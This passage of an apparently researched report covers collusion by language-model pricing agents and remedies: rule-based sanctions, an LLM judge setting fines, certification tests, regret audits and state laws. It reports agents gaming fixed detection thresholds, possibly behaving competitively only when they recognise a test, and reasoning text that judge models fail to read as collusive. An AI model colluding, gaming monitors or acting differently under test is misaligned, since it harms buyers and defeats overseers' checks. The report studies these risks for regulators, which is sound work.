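The 0-to-4 severity score depends on how far specialisation and concentration exceed their competitive values. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their mean. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly.

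| Score | Specialisation above competitive level | Concentration above competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | none | and none |
| 1, mild | any | or any |
| 2, moderate | more than 25% | or more than 15% |
| 3, strong | more than 75% | or more than 50% |
| 4, severe | more than 150% | or more than 80% |

Lower thresholds apply when both measures are high. For example, a run also counts as severe if specialisation is more than 100 percent above the competitive level and concentration is more than 50 percent above it.

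In the sanctioned runs, a program without any language model checks each round for four signals:

- both firms changing their output sharply in the same direction
- the firms' quantities staying unusually close together for several rounds
- high concentration
- high specialisation

When the program finds enough evidence, it opens a case, and published rules determine what follows. A firm in good standing first receives a warning without a fine. If the problem continues, the firm pays a fine of 35 percent of its profit for the round, rising to 75 and then 100 percent, with a minimum of 200. Persistent coordination can lead to suspension, which stops the firm's production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

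Firms can also regain good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and after two rounds of improvement a firm earns a credit that lowers its fine rate by one step. Otherwise, a firm already paying the top rate would have little reason to change its behaviour.

The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of how strict this ladder is. With the demand figures from the experiment the study replicates, each firm earns about 1,444 per round by competing. If the firms divide the products perfectly and restrict output to the monopoly level, each earns 1,800, a gain of 356. A 35 percent fine would take 630 of that, so it would have to apply in about 56 percent of rounds to cancel the gain. At the top rate, 20 percent of rounds would be enough.

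### What the sanctions achieved

The study ran 90 markets under each condition.

| Outcome | No sanctions | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored severe | 50.0% | 5.6% |
| Runs scored strong or severe | 71.1% | 24.4% |
| Specialisation above competitive level, more specialised firm | 137% | 27% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 18% |

Severity fell in all six pairings of models, to between 1.53 (two Grok-4 Fast firms) and 2.07 (two GPT-5 Mini firms). The effect was much larger and more consistent than that of the written code of conduct in the same market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fine rates and other settings in pilot runs and fixed them before collecting these results, so the improvement doesn't come from tuning the rules to the reported runs.

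The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs received at least one sanction. The first sanction usually took effect around round 5. The rules blocked 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. No run reached a severity score of 0.

In addition to any fines, each firm received a notice every round stating what the regulator was monitoring, whether the firm was under review, what it had paid and how to recover. The notice also advised firms to diversify across products and showed the rival's status. No group received the notices without fines, or the fines without notices, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The written code had also told firms not to specialise, with little effect, which suggests that advice alone was not enough. But the code didn't regularly update firms on their own standing,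 and such updates might have helped even without fines.

### A good score with high prices

The detector and the severity score rely on nearly the same measures, so firms that learn to avoid triggering the detector will also lower their score. Neither uses prices directly. Suppose both firms start from competitive output and gradually cut their production of each product by 20 percent. Specialisation, concentration and the relative gap between the firms' quantities don't change, and the severity score is 0. But the price rises from 63.3 to 70.7, and each firm earns about 10 percent more than it would by competing.

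The written code prohibited this kind of output restriction, but none of the detector's four signals would catch it if the firms moved slowly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16 percent with sanctions, which suggests that the firms did not make up for lost specialisation by restricting output. But the fines account for some of that fall, and without price data we cannot tell how much buyers gained.

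A detector for this market should therefore also compare total output or price with the competitive level. That would close this gap but require a more accurate estimate of demand.

### Fines chosen by another language model

Riemer and colleagues used a language model, instead of fixed rules, to set fines. They gave this "Warden", which ran on the same model as the sellers, the market's price and profit history and asked it to set a fine for each firm. The prompt made low long-run prices its top priority, but also told it to fine the firms "as little as possible" and to have minimal impact on their profitability.

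| Sellers' prompt | Sellers | Price without fines | Price with fines | Profit gain without | Profit gain with | Share of profit fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 2 | 1.669 | 1.641 | 0.442 | 0.393 | 4.2% |
| Maximise profit | 3 | 1.551 | 1.629 | 0.154 | 0.308 | 2.8% |
| Hints at collusion | 2 | 1.660 | 1.691 | 0.323 | 0.465 | 4.8% |
| Hints at collusion | 3 | 1.684 | 1.611 | 0.418 | 0.281 | 5.4% |
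| Orders collusion | 2 | 1.782 | 1.736 | 0.611 | 0.559 | 4.1% |
| Orders collusion | 3 | 1.832 | 1.864 | 0.642 | 0.748 | 2.8% |

With two sellers and the plain profit prompt, the price fell by 0.028, far less than the margin of error. Prices fell in three of the six conditions and rose in the other three. The only change larger than the combined margin of error was a price increase in the condition with three profit-maximising sellers, which could be chance given that there were six comparisons.

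The fines were too small to deter the sellers. At a profit gain of 0.393, each seller earned about 4.5 more per period than it would have by competing, while a fine of 4.2 percent took only about 1.1. The Warden could hardly have closed that gap under its instructions.

Garra's penalty took a similar share of profit in the P1 runs, 4.74 percent, but prices fell much further. The total paid is therefore a poor measure of deterrence. An effective penalty may collect very little, because sellers avoid the prices that trigger it. Under Garra's formula, the share of profit an agent could expect to pay rose rapidly with its price, to nearly half at the monopoly price. Riemer and colleagues don't report whether the Warden's fines rose with the price. If they didn't, sellers couldn't reduce them by charging less.

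### Fixed rules or a judge, hidden or announced

The results favour fixed rules, but they don't rule out a language-model judge. The Warden was a small model that had trouble setting its own prices, and its prompt told it to be lenient. A stronger model with a clear schedule of fines might do better. It could also consider events that a formula misses, such as a strike at a supplier. But sellers can't easily learn what to avoid if a judge responds differently to the same price on different days. They could also try to persuade a judge that reads their explanations as well as their prices.

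One compromise is to calculate the fine by formula and let a judge, human or machine, lower it but not raise it, and only for stated reasons. A seller would then know the maximum fine, and an auditor could check the judge's reasons.

Keeping the rule secret makes its exact thresholds harder to exploit, but the agent then has to learn from unexplained changes in its profit. Under Garra's rule, two sellers holding the monopoly price from the start would see their profit drop from 33.75 to about 18.6 in period 25, although nothing in the market had changed, and they might attribute the drop to each other's behavior. Announcing the rule lets agents respond before they have paid much in fines, but they may then aim for the most profitable price it allows.

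A better experiment would use one market and the same expected fines throughout, and vary only whether a formula or a judge sets them and whether the agents know. It would also report prices after the fines end.

A secret fine is hard to imagine outside a simulation. Real fines go to a company, often years after the offence, and don't appear in the daily profit figures that a pricing agent reads. Unless the firm changes those figures or the prompt, the agent will carry on as before.

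A firm could solve this problem by having its software subtract an internal penalty from the profit it shows the agent each period, using a formula like Garra's. The firm would need to estimate the competitive price, and it could make moderate overpricing unprofitable by lowering the 0.2 threshold or raising the damages. But a firm that does this gives up profit if its rivals collude, so it would need a strong reason, such as a serious risk of real fines.

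### Fining sellers who have done nothing wrong

Both rule-based systems calculate the competitive outcome from a demand formula that real regulators don't have. Riemer and colleagues warn that prices can be high for reasons other than collusion, so a rule based only on outcomes may penalise lawful conduct.

An increase in costs alone can cause this. If the unit cost in the standard test market rises from 1 to 1.2, the competitive price rises from 1.473 to 1.65. A regulator still using the old benchmark would calculate a price index of 0.39. Under Garra's formula, two sellers competing perfectly would lose about 10 percent of their profit to penalties.

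A fine tied to prices also penalizes sellers that overcharge by mistake, though this is less clearly a flaw in the rule. Two sellers at 2.312, the price that GPT-5-mini agents reached in an earlier experiment, would lose nearly all their profit under Garra's rule. Even without the fine, they would have earned almost as much by competing, so it would mainly punish incompetence. Buyers would still benefit if the fine led the firms to replace or correct their agents.

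A fine that targets the wrong conduct is worse than one that targets the wrong price level. In *Will Regulation Break the Algorithmic Cartel?*, Stanomir, Badiu and Chicu (2026) had four language models play 1,000 rounds of a simple market game. In each round, a model chose between a "cooperative" option that supported market stability and an "aggressive" option that cut prices. In the last 200 rounds, "anti-trust" monitoring deducted a flat five points each time a model chose to cut prices.

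Stanomir and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated regulation can disrupt collusion and push firms towards compliance. But their game fined price cuts, which antitrust law is supposed to protect. GPT-4o mini chose the cooperative option in 91 percent of the fined rounds, up from 3.5 percent in the phase before, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 66 percent, up from 1 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview mostly kept cutting prices and earned far more. The experiment shows that some models respond strongly to a fine even when it makes the market less competitive.

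### How sellers can work around the rules

Sellers can use any threshold to judge how much overpricing is safe. Under Garra's rule, two sellers with a steady price index of 0.2 pay almost nothing and earn 25.8 each, 16 percent more than by competing. Similarly, in Martini's (2005) model of human cartels, firms could avoid an investigation by showing the authority that their collusion was moderate and would stay that way, and they still earned more than normal profits.

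Sellers can also influence the benchmark, because courts often estimate the competitive price from what firms charge after a cartel ends. Harrington's *Post-Cartel Pricing During Litigation* shows that this gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level while the case continues. If two sellers in the standard test market had colluded at 1.925 and then held their price at 1.60 during the lawsuit, the estimated damages would fall by about 28 percent, and the sellers would earn more during the lawsuit than by competing. A court could avoid this by calculating the benchmark from costs and buyers' responses to price changes, if it had good data on both.

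Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, finds that antitrust laws may even make a cartel more stable and so allow it to charge more. For example, a price war draws attention, which gives every member another reason not to start one. The detector in the quantity market has this problem because it flags firms that change output sharply in the same direction, so it would flag two firms that abandon a cartel and expand production together. A safer rule would respond only to joint cuts in output, as Garra's formula responds only to price rises.

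### Whether buyers end up paying

Sellers may pass a fine on to their customers, depending on how the authority calculates it. A fine that is a fixed amount or a constant share of profit doesn't change the most profitable price. Damages based on the overcharge lower that price, provided that the benchmark used to measure the overcharge is above cost.

A fine based on revenue raises the most profitable price because it acts like an increase in unit cost. If colluding sellers expect to pay 10 percent of their revenue in fines (for instance, a 20 percent fine with a one-in-two chance of detection), the monopoly price in the standard test market rises from 1.925 to about 1.96. Authorities base fines on sales because sales are easier to measure than an overcharge, but this kind of fine gives an agent that already charges the monopoly price a reason to charge even more.

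Suspending a seller can hurt buyers more than any fine would, because it removes a competitor. In the quantity market, if one firm were the only seller of both products and could make 100 units in total, it would earn the most by making 55 units of its cheaper product and 45 of the other. Their prices would be 72.5 and 77.5, compared with 63.3 under competition. A regulator could avoid this by suspending the pricing agent instead of the firm and requiring a person or a simpler program to set prices in the meantime.

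## Certification before use and random audits afterwards

A fine only deters overpricing if an authority can tell a competitive agent from a colluding one. An auditor can look at how the agent behaves in a test market, what prices it has charged in the real one, and the reasoning text it wrote before each price. Only the test market is available before the firm starts using the agent.

Riemer and colleagues, in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, want regulators to require such a test. They would presume that reasoning models collude and make firms show otherwise before letting one set prices. They don't design the full test, but they list what it needs:

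- The test markets stay off the public internet and change often, so that nobody can tune a model to them.
- Examiners judge the agent by its prices and profits, whatever it says about its intentions. Low profits are not enough, because the price must also be near the competitive level.
- The agent plays against copies of itself and against known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template. An extra system prompt, further fine-tuning or a change to the model's activations voids it.

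The standard test market would break the first rule because several papers print its competitive price of 1.473, and a model trained on them might recall it. An examiner could create new benchmarks with very little work by changing the costs and the differentiation parameter. Applying the second rule, an examiner would have caught the 7B model that earned low profits and charged 1.900 under a collusion ban.

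Examiners also need to check their tests on agents whose behaviour they already know, as Tran and Yu did for their forced price cuts. They told one model to hold the monopoly price and to respond to any price cut by charging the competitive price for one period. It lowered its price by 1.72 times the size of the cut, whereas a seller that only maximises current profit would have lowered its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the cut. They also told gpt-oss-20b to care only about the current period, so it had no reason to punish a rival. Its price still tended to follow its rival's previous price, a pattern that Fish and colleagues had read as a sign of retaliation. An examiner who relied on that pattern could therefore fail an agent that was not retaliating.

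A handful of test runs is too few to judge an agent. If an agent reaches cartel-like prices in one market out of ten, an examiner needs 29 independent runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. The cost is modest, at least for simple markets, since Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's models for their entire study.

### How much one certificate should cover

A narrow certificate might cover one product, prompt, price scale and region, while a broad one would cover a model in all its uses. Riemer and colleagues' steering vector worked in several settings and model families, which they find encouraging for broad certificates. They add that a certificate means little unless this easily applied intervention is also hard to remove.

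The results of Bichler and colleagues support narrow certificates. In one of the competitive set-ups, the model saw a summary instead of the full price history and gave probabilities for a range of prices. Software then drew the next 25 prices from those probabilities. They conclude that auditing the prompt and the model isn't enough. A certificate would also have to fix the form of the answer, the history the agent sees and how often the firm consults it.

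That is a lot for a retailer with thousands of products to hold fixed. One compromise is to certify a range of settings by testing random combinations from within it. The firm could then change a product or a price scale without a new certificate, but would still need one to change how it runs the agent.

### Agents that recognise the test

A pricing agent might compete when it recognises that it is being tested and collude afterwards, even if nobody intended it to. Riemer and colleagues compare this danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that cut emissions during official tests.

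None of these pricing studies directly measured whether agents recognize tests. Garra's antitrust warning lowered prices by 0.148 under the P1 wording, which gives a rough idea of how much recognizing a test might lower them. That warning also mentioned penalties, so merely suspecting a test may have a smaller effect.

Reading the agent's text for signs that it suspects a test is unlikely to help, as the steering experiments below show. Riemer and colleagues suggest using probes to estimate from the model's internal activations whether it believes it is being tested, and then steering it toward the opposite belief. This requires access to the model's internals, which a firm renting a model from OpenAI or Google doesn't have.

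Replaying real prompts is a cheaper safeguard. Since the prompt holds everything the agent remembers, an auditor can feed the certified model the prompts the firm logged last month and compare its answers with the prices the firm posted. The text is the same, so nothing in it could make the model behave differently in the replay. A mismatch would suggest that the firm had changed something. But answers also vary randomly, so the auditor would have to run each prompt many times and compare the spread of answers with the posted prices. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of a market on their own servers, the copies agreed in 94 to 98 percent of calls, but through OpenAI's service they agreed in only 23 to 45 percent.

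A replay covers only situations that have already come up, so it can't show how the agent would respond to a price cut that no rival has tried.

### Measuring regret in the price record

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) distrust simulated tests altogether. A pricing algorithm can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so an examiner may miss the ones on which it colludes. They propose auditing data from actual use instead.

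The audit measures regret, which is the profit a seller gave up by not using a better pricing rule against the prices its rivals actually charged. A seller already making its best reply to those prices has no regret. A colluding seller passes up a profitable price cut every period because it expects its rivals to respond. The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so it counts the forgone profit as regret.

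The auditor considers every rule $\sigma$ that replaces each price with another, always in the same way, such as "whenever you charged 1.90, charge 1.70 instead". With unit cost $c$, price $p_t$ in period $t$, and $x_t(p)$ for what the seller would have sold in that period at price $p$, regret over $T$ periods is

$$R=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big].$$

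In a ten-period example set in the standard test market with three possible prices, both sellers charge 1.90 in five periods and 1.50 in the other five.

| Price both charged | Periods | Own profit at 1.50 | Own profit at 1.70 | Own profit at 1.90 | Gain from best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 5 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 6.3 |
| 1.50 | 5 | 23.4 | 19.8 | 13.6 | 0 |

The best rule replaces 1.90 with 1.70 and leaves 1.50 unchanged. It gains 6.3 in half of the periods, so regret is about 3.1 per period.

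A weaker version compares the seller only with the best single price for the whole record. Here that price is 1.50, and regret drops to about 1.8. Hartline and colleagues show that the weaker version can miss collusion completely. In their example, one seller can tell which buyers are unwilling to pay much and offers them 0.30, while both sellers charge everybody else a collusive 0.66. The weaker version detects no regret, because no single price would have earned that seller more. The stronger version does detect it, because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. The later paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), proves that the weaker version can also pass two sellers with collusive prices when neither has private information.

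### Running the audit

The auditor doesn't need the source code or the rivals' prices. The procedure in the 2024 paper is:

1. For each period, the seller's software logs the probability it gave to every possible price, the price it then drew, and the quantity sold.
2. The auditor estimates what other prices would have sold by giving rare prices more weight. A sale at a price the software chose 1 percent of the time counts a hundredfold.
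3. The auditor calculates regret for every unit cost the seller might plausibly have and keeps the lowest figure.
4. The auditor adds a margin for error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a chosen tolerance $r$.

If the software can choose among $k$ prices up to a maximum $\bar p$, uses each with probability at least $\underline\pi$, and the auditor accepts an error rate of $\alpha$, then enough data means

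$$T\;\geq\;2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^{2}.$$

The formula measures demand as a share of potential buyers, so profits from the standard test market have to be divided by 100. Two sellers charging the monopoly price then have a regret of 0.0745. If there are ten prices up to 2.00, each used at least 1 percent of the time, and the error rate is 5 percent, the auditor needs about 49 billion periods to fail these sellers reliably, which is more than five million years for a seller that reprices hourly.

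The number is so large because the guarantee holds for any pattern of demand, including one designed to fool the auditor. An auditor who assumes stable demand could use far less data. If the 100 potential buyers decide independently, five scattered trials of a price of 1.66 would be enough to show that it earns more than a price of 1.925 when the rival charges the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is large and recommend the method for online markets with many transactions. The audit's definition is good, but its guarantee will remain impractical until someone finds a way to lower the data requirement, which is still an open problem.

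The 2025 refinement drops the requirement that sellers try every price. For a price the seller never used, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data and with the rule that raising a price never increases sales. Hartline and colleagues call the resulting measure pessimistic regret. They also show that when the software doesn't record the probability of choosing each price, the auditor can estimate it from how often the price appears, provided the pricing rule changes slowly.

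This helps a seller that skips a few prices, but not one that never tries other prices. Suppose an agent always charges 1.50 and sells 46.8 units. The auditor has to assume that the agent could also have sold 46.8 units at 2.00, and so fails it. Language-model agents often settle on one price, so many honest ones would fail the audit.

The 2024 paper addresses missing data by having software occasionally replace the agent's price with a random one. In the standard test market, a competitive seller would lose about 3 percent of its profit if the software chose randomly among ten prices between 1.10 and 2.00 in a tenth of all periods. Rivals might also mistake the random low prices for undercutting and start a price war, which would be good for buyers but hard to explain to the firm.

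### Who would pass and who would fail

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* contains the best-known objection. If one seller uses an algorithm that guarantees low regret, its rival can profit by posting fixed high prices, whatever the first seller does. The low-regret seller then settles on prices just below its rival's, and both earn more than they would under competition. Neither seller threatens the other, and the paper suggests that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need rethinking.

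Hartline and colleagues reply that the rival would fail the audit. If both sellers have vanishing regret, prices can't stay above the competitive range. In the earlier example, where the slow seller charges 1.64 and the fast one charges 1.54, the fast seller has no regret, but the slow one could have earned about 1.6 more per period by charging 1.50.

I find the reply convincing as logic but awkward as policy.

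Auditing works only if it covers every seller in the market, and a seller that fails may simply be a shop whose printed catalogue fixes its prices for a week.

Sellers can also fail the audit through incompetence. The GPT-5-mini agents that priced near cost would fail despite their low prices, because they gave up about 5.6 per period. Hartline and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use an algorithm that doesn't optimise. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise counts it as an advantage that regulators can identify sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes, as well as those whose algorithms have learned tit-for-tat. The audit would also catch Tran and Yu's pair of agents that held a price of 2.00, because each gave up 10.4 per period, even though a test for retaliation found that neither punished price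 cuts.

Moderate collusion is harder to catch because regret shrinks faster than the overcharge as the shared price falls. Regret is 7.45 at the monopoly price but only 0.5 at a shared price of 1.60. If the auditor accepts a regret of 1, two sellers can share a price of about 1.65 and earn 30 percent more than they would by competing.

Uncertainty about costs has a similar effect. If the auditor thinks a unit might cost 1.2 when it costs 1, a shared price of 1.65 looks competitive. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with two Q-learning sellers over a million rounds. The sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit in the first case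 and pass in the second. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, and note that software vendors could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

Neither paper applies the audit to language-model sellers. Tran and Yu cite a 2026 study by Nakamura and colleagues that also uses regret to audit for collusion, so this gap may be closing.

### Sellers that share a model

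An auditor who examines one firm at a time can miss a pattern that only appears across firms. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for auctions in which the highest bidder wins. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always bid the same amount, it averages 1/2, and the auctioneer loses a quarter of the revenue. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so no amount of data on one bidder would reveal the difference.

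Regret doesn't reliably reveal coordination either. Honest bidders whose bids are erratic also have regret, and in Xu and colleagues' simulations they had more of it than the coordinated bidders. An auditor who tolerates enough regret to pass the honest bidders would therefore pass the coordinated ones too. This assumes that the erratic part of the bids is a real mistake rather than a response to information the auditor lacks.

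Bidders might coordinate like this without meaning to, because they use the same language model. Xu and colleagues had 20 models bid under three prompts each. After removing the effect of everything the agents could see, they found a small but real correlation of 0.053 between bids from two agents running the same model, and practically zero for different models. The correlation faded when they made the models' answers more random. They also calculate revenue losses of roughly 5 to 11 percent for groups of five bidders, but those figures come from another market, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 and no language models.

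One recommendation is to count how many independent decision-makers a market has instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. For pricing agents, an auditor could start by recording which model each seller uses.

### Reading the reasoning text

The steering experiments suggest that an agent's reasoning text is weak evidence of collusion, even though it can provide a full explanation before every price, which no human manager writes down. Riemer and colleagues had steered the 7B model from competitive pricing to strong collusion. They then asked seven judge models, among them Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, how likely it was from the text that the agent was colluding. Across the judges, the correlation between steering strength and the answers was 0.025 (p = 0.867). When the judges instead gave a score from 1 to 10, the correlation was −0.277 (p = 0.054), so if anything the scores fell as steering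 toward collusion increased.

Steering is an unusual intervention, and it may make an agent's text a poorer guide to its behaviour than it is in ordinary use. The agent's text did look more collusive to the judges when the prompt openly ordered it to collude, but an auditor could find that order more easily by reading the prompt.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ask whether an agent is safe if its text accurately describes how it sets prices. They ran nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. They used each agent's text to identify which factors it claimed to respond to, and its prices to estimate which ones it did respond to. They also compared each agent's stated intention to compete or cooperate with its conduct.

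Models that reported their pricing honestly did not necessarily price competitively. The most collusive model accurately reported that it meant to cooperate, but misdescribed what its prices depended on. With three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of who was responding to whom, and still kept prices above the competitive level. The three-seller measure is rather coarse, because it only records whether each firm refers to each of the others in at least 5 of 300 rounds, which a model that writes a lot can easily do. But the main point doesn't depend on this measure, because an agent can truthfully write that it is matching its rival's price to avoid a price war and still charge as much as an agent that hides it.

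The text can also raise false alarms. In Tran and Yu's experiments, untrained open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate. An auditor can use such remarks to decide which agents to test first, but shouldn't pass or fail an agent because of them.

### How often to audit, and what to charge

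Audits are expensive, so an authority would probably check sellers at random and penalise the ones it catches. Suppose it audits a seller with probability $a$ in each period, and an audit catches a colluding seller with probability $d$. To cancel the gain of 11.45 per period from colluding at the monopoly price, the penalty must be at least

$$S=\frac{11.45}{a\,d}.$$

With a 1 percent chance of an audit and a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty is 2,290, or about 68 periods of monopoly profit. This equals the gain from 200 periods of collusion, the average time before a seller would be caught.

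If an audit also wrongly flags a competitive seller with probability $f$, a seller can be penalized even when it competes, so the penalty has to rise to $11.45/(a(d-f))$. In the table, the audit chance stays at 1 percent.

| Colluders caught per audit | Competitive sellers wrongly flagged | Penalty needed | Periods of monopoly profit | Expected cost to a competitive seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
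| 50% | 0% | 2,290 | 68 | none |
| 90% | 0% | 1,272 | 38 | none |
| 50% | 1% | 2,337 | 69 | 1.0% of profit |
| 50% | 5% | 2,544 | 75 | 5.7% of profit |
| 90% | 5% | 1,347 | 40 | 3.0% of profit |
| 50% | 25% | 4,580 | 136 | 51% of profit |

More frequent audits don't help the competitive seller. Auditing five times as often allows a penalty one fifth as large, but the seller then pays it five times as often. Only a more accurate audit lowers the figures in the last column. Even with a 5 percent error rate, many flagged sellers are innocent if collusion is rare. When one seller in ten colludes and audits catch half of the colluders, nearly half of all flagged sellers are innocent.

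One solution is to require a second, independent audit before imposing a penalty. If each audit catches 50 percent of colluders and wrongly flags 5 percent of competitive sellers, the cost to a competitive seller falls from 5.7 to about 0.5 percent of profit. The penalty needed rises to about 4,630, because only a quarter of colluders fail both audits.

For a real firm, the time between audits matters more than the number of pricing periods. If an authority audits once a year on average and detects half of the colluders, the penalty needed to deter collusion is two years of collusive gains, or about eight months of monopoly profit, whether the firm reprices hourly or weekly.

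These figures all assume collusion at the monopoly price of 1.925. At a shared price of 1.60, each seller gains only 4.9 per period, but regret is so low that an audit might catch the collusion, say, 5 percent of the time. Deterring it would then take a penalty of 9,800, more than four times the 2,290 that deters collusion at the monopoly price. A flat penalty of 2,290 would give sellers a reason to lower their price to 1.60 and stay there.

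No published experiment appears to have tested random audits on language-model pricing agents. Garra's penalty comes closest, but it was a steady deduction, and occasional large fines could work very differently. With a 1 percent chance of an audit in each period and a 50 percent chance that an audit detects collusion, more than a fifth of colluding sellers would finish a 300-period run without a fine. An agent shown the last 100 periods would have no fine to learn from about 60 percent of the time. However, the firm's managers would know about the audits, and they choose the model and write the prompt. An experiment should therefore compare agents that are told the odds and the penalty with agents that have to discover them, and keep the expected fine the same as in a market with a steady deduction.

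## Who can impose each remedy, and what law already requires

Audits and fines require someone with the power to impose them. Sellers could adopt many of the other remedies on their own, but they profit from high prices.

In the standard test market, each seller earns 33.75 per period under full collusion and 22.30 under competition. An agent that reliably ended collusion would cost its owner 11.45 per period, about a third of the collusive profit, plus the cost of testing and installing it. Buyers lose about 39 per period to collusion, while the two sellers together gain about 23, so in principle buyers could pay the sellers to compete and still be better off. But the loss averages only about 0.39 for each of the 100 potential buyers, and few people would organise or sue over so little.

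### Why a firm might compete anyway

The risk of paying damages could outweigh the extra profit from charging the monopoly price. California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, allows treble damages, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). At the monopoly price, each seller overcharges its buyers by 16.5 per period. Treble damages would be 49.5, so a 23 percent chance of paying them would cancel the extra profit. Managers who had fixed prices by email might well face a risk that high, but two firms whose agents had independently drifted towards higher prices would not, because in most places neither has broken the law.

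Prompers, Ford and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI* (2026) that a compliance programme may help show that a firm took precautions, but that neither the European Commission nor the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) will reduce a fine because of it.

Reputation is a weaker motive. A scandal would have to drive away about 34 percent of the customers of a seller charging the monopoly price before the seller lost as much as it would by competing. Customers are also unlikely to find out, since a price that two agents have kept high looks like any other high price.

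A firm's best commercial reason to compete is a rival that keeps its price high. If the rival stays at 1.925, the firm's most profitable cut is to 1.66, which raises its profit from 33.75 to 41.2 per period. But if the rival eventually responds and both sellers end up earning 22.30 per period, the cut increases the firm's total profit only if the rival waits for more than about 61 percent of the firm's planning period, or 221 days of a year. A rival could wait that long, since some models stop responding to rivals, but the cut wouldn't bring the price all the way down to the competitive level.

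Competition between software vendors may not help either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that vendors would compete over how quickly and effectively their agents reach collusive prices. In the standard market, a vendor that supplied both sellers could charge each up to 11.45 more per period for an agent that colluded.

### What each adopter can do

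| Adopter | Remedies it can impose | What it can verify | What it costs | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling firm | Instructions, choice of model, internal penalties, a cap in its own software | Its own prompts, costs and logs, but not its rivals' | Little for testing, up to 11.45 per period in lost profit | It can act fastest but has the least reason to |
| Model developer | Training, steering, terms of use | Behaviour in simulated markets, but not demand in each customer's market | Training runs, and customers who leave for a more profitable agent | One change reaches many sellers, but some can undo it by prompting or fine-tuning |
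| Platform | Rules on display, repricing and price data | Every price and sale on its site, but not sellers' costs | Little to run, but commission income falls if prices fall far enough | It has the best data and mixed motives |
| Competition authority | Fines, audits, data limits in settlements | Records it can compel firms to hand over | Economists, lawyers and often years of work | It can obtain the evidence but usually has to prove an agreement |
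| Legislature | Certification, logging duties, price rules, new offences | Nothing without an agency to do the checking | Little to pass a law, much more to enforce it | It can bind every seller at once and prohibit conduct that is now lawful |

California's Department of Justice expected no significant cost from the state's new pricing-algorithm law, but according to the legislature's analysis, the cost depends on whether the attorney general brings cases. An eight-hour court day, estimated in the analysis at about $10,500 in staff workload, costs more than 40 times what Tran and Yu spent on OpenAI's models for their whole study. Testing a real firm's agent would cost more than their study did, but probably far less than a trial.

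### What the law covers in late 2026

The table lists the main measures and shows whether each applies to independent agents, meaning agents whose owners share no private data and have made no agreement. The dates for the state laws come mainly from Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

| Measure | Status | Conduct covered | Reaches independent agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | In force since January 2026 | Shared pricing algorithms used in a conspiracy or with coercion | No, but it makes suing easier |
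| California, AB 1776 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Monopolisation by a single firm | Only if a seller has substantial market power and abuses it |
| New York, rent law | In force since December 2025 | Software that collects several owners' rental data and recommends terms | Possibly |
| Connecticut, rent law | In force since January 2026 | Software that uses competitors' nonpublic data | No |
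| New Jersey, FAIR Act | Takes effect in July 2027 | Coordinated rents, including by tacit agreement | Possibly |
| UK competition law | In force | Agreements and concerted practices, plus market investigations | Only through market investigations |
| EU competition law | In force | Agreements and concerted practices | Generally not |

#### California

AB 325 is the broadest of the state laws because it isn't limited to one industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence a price (GovBuddy, *AB 325*, 2025). The data can be public, as Alston & Bird (2025) also warn. A language model could therefore meet the definition if two rivals both rent it and show it each other's posted prices.

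Even when an algorithm meets the definition, a firm breaks the law only if it uses or distributes the algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coerces somebody into adopting a price the algorithm recommends. An early draft aimed to prohibit algorithms that relied on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that approach, according to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025).

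The statute doesn't define "coerces", so a plaintiff might argue that an agent coerces its rival by answering every price cut with a price war. But the pressure would have to push the rival towards a price that a shared algorithm had recommended, so the argument wouldn't apply to two firms with separate tools.

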